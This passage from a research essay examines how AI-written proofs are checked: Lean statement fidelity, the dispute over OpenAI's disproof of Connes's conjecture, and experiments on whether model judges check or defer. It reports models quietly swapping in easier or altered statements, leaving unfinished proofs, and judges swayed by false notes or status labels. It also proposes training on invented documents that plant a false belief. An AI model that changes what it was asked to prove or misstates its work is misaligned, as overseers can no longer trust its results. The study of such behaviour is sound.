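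A model may also prove a different statement from the one the user asked it to prove. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes replace a question with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Che and colleagues tested for this by altering 50 theorems, mostly into false ones, and asking Qwen3.5-122B to prove them without changing the statements. In 100 runs with the default prompt, it declined 78 times. Once, it restored a hypothesis the researchers had removed, which made the statement true again, and four times it left a `sorry` in the proof. Their software blocked all five files.

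Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to guard against all of this. It takes a trusted copy of the conjecture and a submitted proof, and requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical in both. It allows only the three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof in the kernel instead of relying on the model's own run. The trusted copy must still state the conjecture correctly. For 18 conjectures in their benchmark, software wrote the formal statement and Bloom checked it.

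### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. One disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, a structure that is built from the group but can lose information about it. The conjecture, as Weisstein states it in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, is that the algebra completely determines the group if the group meets two conditions.

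The first condition is ICC, short for infinite conjugacy classes. An ICC group is an infinite group in which every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are elements of the form hgh⁻¹. The second condition is Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, if a group with this property acts by rotations on a space and almost fixes some direction, it fixes some direction exactly.

Two groups with four elements show how an algebra can lose information about its group. One is the numbers 0 to 3, added so that 4 counts as 0. The other is pairs of binary digits, added without carrying. They differ because every element of the second gives zero when added to itself, while 1 + 1 is 2 in the first. Both have the same algebra, four separate copies of the complex numbers. They don't refute the conjecture because they are finite and the order of addition doesn't matter, so each element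 is conjugate only to itself.

OpenAI's construction uses the same difference on an infinite scale. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains that it starts with two commutative groups, D₁ and D₂. Every element of D₁ gives zero when added to itself, but some elements of D₂ do not. The construction combines each group with the same larger group, H, which moves its elements around. The two combined groups differ, but their algebras are the same because each algebra depends on how H acts on a space derived from D₁ or D₂, not on how the elements add up.

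For a combined group to be ICC, H must send every non-zero element of D to infinitely many different elements. An element that H fixed would commute with the whole group, so its only conjugate would be itself.

J. L. Nielsen objected that the construction fails the conjecture's conditions. In the abstract of his paper, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), he says that he traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, found two independent failures and formalized both in Lean, and that the conjecture remains open. According to a news report by 梦晨 (2026), *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*, Nielsen says that one of the groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). He argues that the lemmas used to establish ICC concern objects obtained by a duality transformation, not the original group, which has a central element (one that commutes with everything).

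He offers three possible explanations. The code's definition of property (T) may differ from Kazhdan's, the proof may cover only part of the group, or the group in the code may not be the one OpenAI describes. He concedes that whether the ICC lemmas apply to the final group depends on how two parts of the construction fit together. He also says he did not independently verify whether the second group is ICC, and that the code may well prove it is.

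Lean's rules should make it impossible for OpenAI's file to prove that a group is ICC and Nielsen's file to prove that the same group is not, using the same definition. So if both files compile, they must differ in their assumptions, their definition of ICC, or the group they describe. Running them again can't show which one matches the conjecture. Nielsen's Lean code needs the same fidelity check he applies to OpenAI's. If his group has a central element but OpenAI's doesn't, his proof can be correct without affecting theirs.

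The decisive evidence would be a line in OpenAI's file where a definition differs from the standard one or the final theorem omits a required condition. Three possible explanations are no substitute for such a line. Anyone defending OpenAI's proof could answer by showing that the definitions in the final theorem match the textbook ones and that the ICC lemmas cover the whole group.

Neither OpenAI nor any specialist appears to have published a reply to Nielsen. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but that was before Nielsen objected. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the computer scientist Senén Barro Ameneiro says that everything points to the ten results being correct. He is speaking about all ten together, and he relies partly on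 the formal verification, which Nielsen disputes is relevant to the conjecture. The experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* complained that two of the other results didn't credit earlier work, which doesn't affect whether this result is correct.

Zhou's paper is stronger evidence that the conjecture is false. He built a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. He keeps D and H fixed and changes only how H acts on D. If his proof is right, the conjecture is false even if Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups. Zhou used Lean for only part of the argument, but he checked it himself, and he thanks another mathematician for a careful reading. His introduction describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T) but doesn't discuss Nielsen's objection.

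Weisstein's encyclopedia entry now lists the conjecture as disproved, citing OpenAI. A model trained on these pages will learn two statuses for it. The model should also distinguish whether the conjecture is false from whether OpenAI's file establishes that, since the conjecture can be false even if the file doesn't prove it.

### Can a model judge statement fidelity?

Che and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B as a judge of whether formal statements matched their informal versions. They used 1,527 statements labeled faithful or unfaithful, mostly textbook exercises that models had formalized. They also used their tool, ProofPatch, to search each statement for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and hypotheses that could be removed. Strict evidence includes only counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. The judge's figures below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall,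 and exclude 40 statements on which the judge gave no readable verdict.

| | Statements flagged as unfaithful | Correct flags | Unfaithful statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict evidence | 47 | 45 | 5% |
| Strict evidence plus removable hypotheses | 85 | 75 | 8% |
| Model judge | 906 | about 792 | 87% |

The software is rarely wrong when it flags a statement, but it misses most unfaithful ones. Che and colleagues explain that the statements it misses are true and consistent but don't match the original claim, for example because their quantifiers are in the wrong order. Finding those requires comparing the formal statement with the informal one, which the judge can do. But the judge also rejects about a fifth of faithful statements. It flagged 78 of the 143 graduate-level statements, and only 40 of those 78 were unfaithful.

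The judge was about as accurate with the software's evidence in its prompt (0.840) as without it (0.845). Che and colleagues explain that the judge already flagged most of the statements that the evidence flags. It flagged 40 of the 47 statements with strict evidence against them. For five of the other seven, the human label matched the software's result. The remaining two were labeled faithful, but they were versions of a textbook exercise that are false when n is 0. The result comes from one open-weight model, so a stronger judge might benefit more or even less.

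### How known status comes back in

When Lean accepts a proof of a result that contradicts what mathematicians expected, it makes sense to read the formal statement more closely. Any error is more likely to be there than in the proof, because Lean's kernel is much less likely to accept a false inference than a person or model is to write a wrong definition.

Suppose a model had received a Lean disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in 2025, before Alpöge's post. The file states the conjecture for polynomial maps over any field, meaning any number system with ordinary addition, multiplication and division, and gives x + x² as a counterexample. Over the two-element field, where 1 + 1 = 0, the derivative is 1 + 2x = 1, yet the map sends both 0 and 1 to 0. The proof is correct, but as Cook notes, the conjecture is about fields of characteristic zero, in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0, however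 many times it is done. The formal statement leaves out that condition, so the disproof doesn't affect the conjecture.

A judge that found the missing condition would be right to reject the file as a disproof of the conjecture. If it instead rejected the file because "the conjecture is open, so the formal statement must be wrong", it would reach the same verdict by deferring to what it already believed, and would also reject a faithful formalization of Alpöge's map. A judge that suspects the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture, but can't find the mismatch, can report that the formal theorem holds and list the definitions it hasn't checked.

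A formal proof of an expected result needs to be read as carefully as a proof of a surprising one. Few people will look for contradictory hypotheses in a proof of a theorem they already believe, and Lean will accept the proof whether or not its hypotheses contradict each other.

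## How to test whether a model checks or defers

Exact calculation and formal proof give experimenters arguments whose correct verdicts are certain. They can show a model one of these arguments, change only the problem's stated status, and see whether the model's verdict changes.

### Two kinds of argument, four labels

The experiment uses correct arguments and near-misses. Each appears with four status labels: the conjecture is open, someone has proved it, someone has refuted it, or no label at all. Every argument goes through all four, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier verdicts. When the argument is a claimed counterexample, a judge that checks and one that defers should give these verdicts:

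| Label | Correct: checking | Correct: deference | Near-miss: checking | Near-miss: deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Depends on stored status | Reject | Depends on stored status |
| Open | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Proved | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Refuted | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |

"Open" and "proved" predict the same verdicts but test different things, because only "proved" gives the judge good grounds for a Moorean reply.

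The prompt should ask whether the supplied argument is correct, not whether the conjecture is true, because a judge could reasonably use the label to answer the second question. The rest of the wording has to stay the same across conditions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned for finding errors wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the effect of a stricter instruction in one condition could easily be mistaken for an effect of the label.

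The prompt without a label needs a neutral sentence about as long as the label, such as one naming the branch of mathematics. Brown and colleagues used this kind of sentence as a placebo. A note that named a reviewer but gave no opinion affected their judge about as much as the placebo did, so the effect of a reviewer's note came from the opinion in it.

### Disguising Alpöge's map

Alpöge's map is a good first test item because its correctness is beyond reasonable doubt. Ramos and colleagues are among those who have formally verified it. But the formula is now famous, so a model trained after July 2026 may recognize it without calculating anything.

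An invertible linear change of variables disguises the map without affecting whether it is a counterexample. For example, put x = a, y = a + b and z = c, then list the outputs as 3F₂, F₁ and F₁ + F₃. Everything should be multiplied out, so that telltale factors such as 1 + xy disappear. By the chain rule, the new determinant is the old one times the determinants of the two linear changes, which are 1 for the inputs and −3 for the outputs:

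$$(-2)\times 1\times(-3) = 6$$

The three colliding points become (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −5/2, 13/2) and (−1, 5/2, 13/2), and their shared image becomes (0, −1/4, −1/4). Other linear changes give as many disguises as the experiment needs. They also make the algebra longer, so every label must appear with the same set of disguises.

Because the prompt leaves out the conjecture's name, a status label can instead refer to the claim that a polynomial map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant never sends two points to the same place. Some models will still recognize the conjecture. In July, several identified it from a message that gave the undisguised formula, its determinant and the three colliding points, but not the conjecture's name.

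The experimenter therefore needs to know what the model believes about the conjecture. Asking for the conjecture's status in a separate conversation, as Cook happened to do, shows what the model believes without the label. Asking again in a conversation that includes the label shows whether the model accepted it. If the model reads that the conjecture is refuted and still calls it open, an unchanged verdict on the map doesn't show that the model ignores the conjecture's status.

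### Making a false map that looks right

In Alpöge's posted formula, the expression 4 + 3xy appears twice. Replacing it with 5 + 3xy in both places makes a near-miss. On the plane x = 0, the altered map's matrix of derivatives has the bottom row (2, 0, 0), and the rest of the calculation gives

$$2\,(10y\cdot 0-1\cdot 1) = -2$$

This is the same value as before, so a judge that tests the determinant only on that plane will find nothing wrong. The point (1, −1, 0) exposes the change. There 1 + xy = 0, and W, the expression shared by the first two components, equals 2. Its derivatives with respect to x, y and z are −3, −1 and 0. The full matrix is

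$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -3 & -2 & 0 \\ 8 & -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is

$$-1\times\big[(-2)(-2)-2\,(-3)\big] = -10$$

The original map gives −2 at the same point. Under the disguise above, the altered map's determinant is 6 wherever a = 0 but 30 at (1, −2, 0).

This near-miss has a weakness as a test item, because the change also separates the three points. The second of them now goes to (−11/8, 27/4, 0), so a judge can reject the map by plugging in coordinates, without looking at the determinant. Changing x³z to x⁵z in the third component of the original map avoids this. At each of the three points x is 0, 1 or −1, so x⁵ equals x³ and the points still collide. The determinant is still −2 where x = 0, but at (1, 0, 1) it is

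$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 7 & 3 \\ -3 & -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = -6$$

A judge that rejects the first near-miss and accepts the second is probably checking the points and taking the determinant on trust.

Near-misses for written proofs take more care. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), a language model changed one line of a real proof to make it wrong but still plausible, for example by replacing "closed interval" with "open interval". Models became much worse at detecting the change as the proofs got longer. But such an edit can leave the line true, since a function that is continuous on a closed interval is also continuous on the open interval inside it, so someone has to confirm that each altered proof fails.

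Planted errors may also differ from errors that models make themselves. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) therefore uses synthetic proofs and proofs written by models, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs overall.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The experiment produces two acceptance rates for each label, one for correct arguments and one for near-misses. A label that lowers both rates could have made the judge worse at telling correct arguments from near-misses, or more reluctant to accept any argument. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, can separate these two effects.

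It assumes that each argument gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge accepts when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for correct and for flawed arguments, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With H for the share of correct arguments accepted and F for the share of flawed ones, they are

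$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(10%) = −1.28. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to accept. Some papers reverse this convention. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that oversee other systems' recommendations, a hit is a correct rejection, so a lower c means a stronger tendency to reject.

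All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Judge | Correct accepted | Near-misses accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Labeled open, mostly reluctant | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Labeled open, less able to tell them apart | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Labeled open, ignores the argument | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |

For the second row, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2%) is −2.05, so

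$$d' = 0.25+2.05 = 2.30, \qquad c = -\tfrac12(0.25-2.05) = 0.90$$

The label mainly makes this judge more reluctant to accept arguments, not worse at mathematics. If half the arguments are correct, its accuracy falls from 90% to 79% when the label appears, but its sensitivity hardly changes, with d′ going from 2.56 to 2.31. A judge with d′ fixed at 2.56 and the same new criterion would accept 65% of correct arguments and 1.5% of near-misses, close to the 60% and 2% in the table.

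The invented starting point is realistic for models from 2025. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 judged 89.3% of model-written proofs correctly, and human judges 90.4%. But overall accuracy doesn't give separate acceptance rates for correct and flawed proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed proofs of hard olympiad problems, or about 15%. That test included no correct proofs, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from it.

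*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 14 models judging answers to questions about images. It kept each answer fixed and added a plausible explanation. Without an explanation, the judges on average accepted 77% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. The average criterion moved 0.39 toward acceptance, with no clear change in average sensitivity. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect. These judges were poor at the task even without explanations, and a status label is not an explanation, but the study shows that a few words can change a judge's threshold without making it much better or worse at the task.

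The method measures a judge's performance but doesn't show how the judge reached each verdict. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives the same caveat. For example, a judge might check exactly as well as before but, because the problem is open, reject a third of the arguments it would otherwise accept. If it then accepts 60% of correct arguments and 6.7% of near-misses, d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.75, although the checking is no worse. Reports should always give both acceptance rates alongside d′ and c.

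Perfect scores also make d′ infinite, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half an acceptance and one trial for each kind of argument, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. With 20 arguments of each kind, d′ then can't exceed about 4, however good the judge is.

### When reluctance is rational

A higher criterion is what we should expect from a sensible judge that can make mistakes and knows that most claims about open problems are wrong. Let s be the evidence for an argument, measured from the midpoint. If the evidence follows two bell curves with the same spread, s multiplies the odds that the argument is correct by a factor whose natural logarithm is d′s. Suppose the judge expects ten false claims for every true one. It should accept an argument only if it is more likely correct than not:

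$$d's+\ln\tfrac{1}{10} > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{\ln 10}{d'} = \frac{2.30}{2.56} = 0.90$$

So an ideal judge with a sensitivity of 2.56 would raise its criterion from 0 to 0.90, exactly as much as the reluctant judge in the table. The shift alone can't show that a judge is irrational.

One way to separate checking from deferring is to tell the model in the prompt that half of the supplied arguments under each label are correct. A model that believes this has no reason to become more suspicious when it sees the label "open", because the label adds no information about how likely an argument is to be wrong.

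But models may not use a stated base rate correctly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had language models judge whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would change its log-odds by the same amount for every text:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 = 2.77$$

The base models, which had only learned to predict text, changed theirs by less than this, while most versions trained further as assistants changed theirs by more. If an assistant overreacts to any statement about how common something is, its overreaction to "open" may have nothing to do with mathematics. The experiment should therefore also include prompts that give no status label but state what share of the arguments is correct, and vary that share. If the label "open" has the same effect as saying that one argument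 in 11 is correct, the judge is treating the label as a base rate of ten to one against.

The label should matter less when the check is more accurate. With a d′ of 2.56, the same ten-to-one suspicion lowers the share of correct arguments the judge accepts from 90% to 65%. With a d′ of 6, it raises the ideal criterion by only 0.38, and the share falls from 99.9% to 99.6%. An exact calculation of a determinant is more reliable than either of these checks, so the label should have almost no effect when the model has computer algebra and uses it, and any sizable effect that remains is deference.

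Some models probably won't meet that standard. Cai and colleagues included 70 easy questions that their judges could answer themselves 93% of the time. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected, from 84% to 77%. But this set contained no correct answers to judge, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from a change in the judges' criterion.

### Making the judge show the error

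A judge that rejects every counterexample labeled "open" gets all the near-misses right without checking anything. Asking the judge to identify the error reveals this. For a polynomial map, the judge should name a point where the determinant differs from its stated value and write out the nine derivatives there, which software can then recompute. The correct map has no such point, so a judge that wrongly rejects it must leave the answer blank or make a mistake that anyone can find.

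Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge rejects 90 of 100 near-misses when they have no label and 98 when they are labeled "open". In both conditions, it correctly identifies an error in 85 of them. The label then produced eight more rejections without helping the judge find more errors.

Asking a model for the error may make it check more carefully. To measure this effect, the experimenter should ask only for a verdict in half of the runs. Asking for the error after the verdict is less likely to change the verdict, but the model may then invent an error to justify it.

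For a written proof, the judge can give the number of the first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports two scores, one for telling valid proofs from invalid ones and another that also requires the judge to identify the first wrong step. A large gap between them means that the judge gave the wrong reason for many correct rejections. The second score can be too harsh when a proof contains several errors, because a judge that finds only a later one gets no credit. Near-miss proofs with a single planted error mostly avoid this problem.

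Judges also describe errors in their own words. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to match a judge's objections to errors that expert referees had already found. GPT-5.5 first writes the essential defect, such as a missing hypothesis, in one sentence, and then decides whether the objection identifies that defect. In a test of deference, the matching model shouldn't be given the status label, since the label could affect its decisions too.

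### Changing what the model already believes

A label in the prompt is a weaker intervention than a belief learned in training, and a model may discount it. Comparing models trained before and after a result tests the effect of learned beliefs more directly. If the successor to a model with an early 2026 cutoff accepts Alpöge's map much more often than that model did, the map's new status could be the reason, but the successor may also be better at algebra or remember the formula.

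Several controls help separate these explanations. Having both models compute equally long determinants unrelated to any conjecture measures their algebra. The disguised map tests whether the newer model relies on recognizing the formula. The near-misses are more informative with the newer model because they resemble a correct counterexample in its training data, so a model that defers to its memory will accept them. The same pair of maps can therefore test for wrongful rejection before the result enters the training data and for wrongful acceptance afterwards.

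A more controlled test is to train a model on invented documents that give the conjecture a false status. One copy of the model can be trained on documents in which someone proved the conjecture decades ago, and another on documents in which someone refuted it. The two sets of documents should match in length, style and mathematical content, and neither should contain the map. Both copies should also take the determinant test, to check whether the training affected their algebra.

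Laubrock ran a training study with a similar structure. Every version of the model was trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and some were also trained on about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Training on correct judgments of news texts improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed them on chat messages, so that it tended to pick the wrong author. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's judgments in unintended ways. Training on documents about a famous conjecture could also do more than change the model's belief about the conjecture's status. For example, it could teach the model that surprising claims are usually right. Training a third copy on documents about an unrelated conjecture would help to detect that.

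### Tools, repeated runs and fresh problems

The experiment should be run both with and without computer algebra. When the model has the software, the log records what it calculated and what it then said. If the software returns a constant determinant of 6 for the disguised map, the three points match, and the model still rejects the map because the conjecture is open, the deference is clear without statistical analysis.

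The number of steps in the log is a poor measure of checking. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, a false expert note was more likely to overturn a correct verdict from the two Claude judges in runs where they took more steps. The two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. Difficult cases may both take more steps and lower a judge's confidence, so these correlations don't show that investigating more makes a judge defer.

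Web search should be off in the main experiment because a model that finds news of the July counterexample can copy the verdict. A separate condition with search would measure how the model weighs a news report against its own calculation.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so each combination of argument and label needs several runs. If an experimenter selects only the arguments that the model judged correctly the first time, the model will misjudge some of them on a second attempt even without a label. A second set of unlabeled runs shows how many.

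Repeated runs are no substitute for more arguments. With one argument of the relevant kind per conjecture, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly 30 correct arguments per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 90% to 60%. For the same chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 2%, it needs about 135 near-misses per label. Thirty disguised versions of Alpöge's map don't count as 30 arguments, because a model that makes a mistake on one may make the same mistake on all of them. Laubrock handled a similar problem by grouping each human text with the AI versions based on it and treating each group as a single unit in the statistics.

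A full experiment therefore needs many conjectures, and it needs new ones whenever solutions to the old ones leak into training data, as Adamczewski warns they may. Finding new ones isn't easy. Jenne and colleagues used models to filter recent papers twice for conjectures that were still open. Even so, nine of their solvers' proofs concerned conjectures that a revised version of the paper or a later preprint had already settled. Experimenters should recheck the literature just before each test and again before publishing.

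### What existing tests cover

No published study seems to have crossed correct and flawed mathematical arguments with labels that call the problem open, proved or refuted. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) has the closest design. It crosses true and false factual claims with real and fabricated citations, using about 55,000 prompts for each of the four combinations, and also presents every claim without a citation. This design can show whether a fabricated citation persuades a model to deny a true claim, but it gives the model no argument to check.

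The table compares tests that have some part of the design.

| Test | What the model works on | What varies for the same item | Main difference from the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 test of 14 models | Alpöge's map | Story around the map, and whether it names the conjecture | No near-miss |
| Sai | 20 solvable problems | Status label | Tests solving, with one tiny model |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* | One solved and one open problem | Nothing | Status and mathematics change together |
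| Petrov and colleagues | False theorems and their true originals | Instruction to check, and who proposed the theorem | Asks for proofs instead of supplying them |
| Sun | 11 valid and 10 flawed proofs | Method of judging | No status label |
| Brown and colleagues | Successful and failed agent tasks | False expert verdict | No mathematical proofs |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Pairs of answers or stories | Source and date labels | No correct verdict |
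| Tapwal and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | Labels for the kind of system that wrote them | No correct verdict |
| *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* | True and false claims | Real, fabricated or no citation | No argument to check |
| Cai and colleagues | Correct and wrong answers about images | Explanation | No status label |
| Laubrock | Human and AI texts | Stated base rate | No argument to check |

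Sai's labels and Sun's proofs come closest to what this test needs. Running each of Sun's 21 proofs three times under each of the four status labels would take only 252 verdicts per model. With so few proofs, the test could detect only large effects. Some current models may also have seen these proofs in training, so a small new set that pairs each correct proof with a near-miss would be better.
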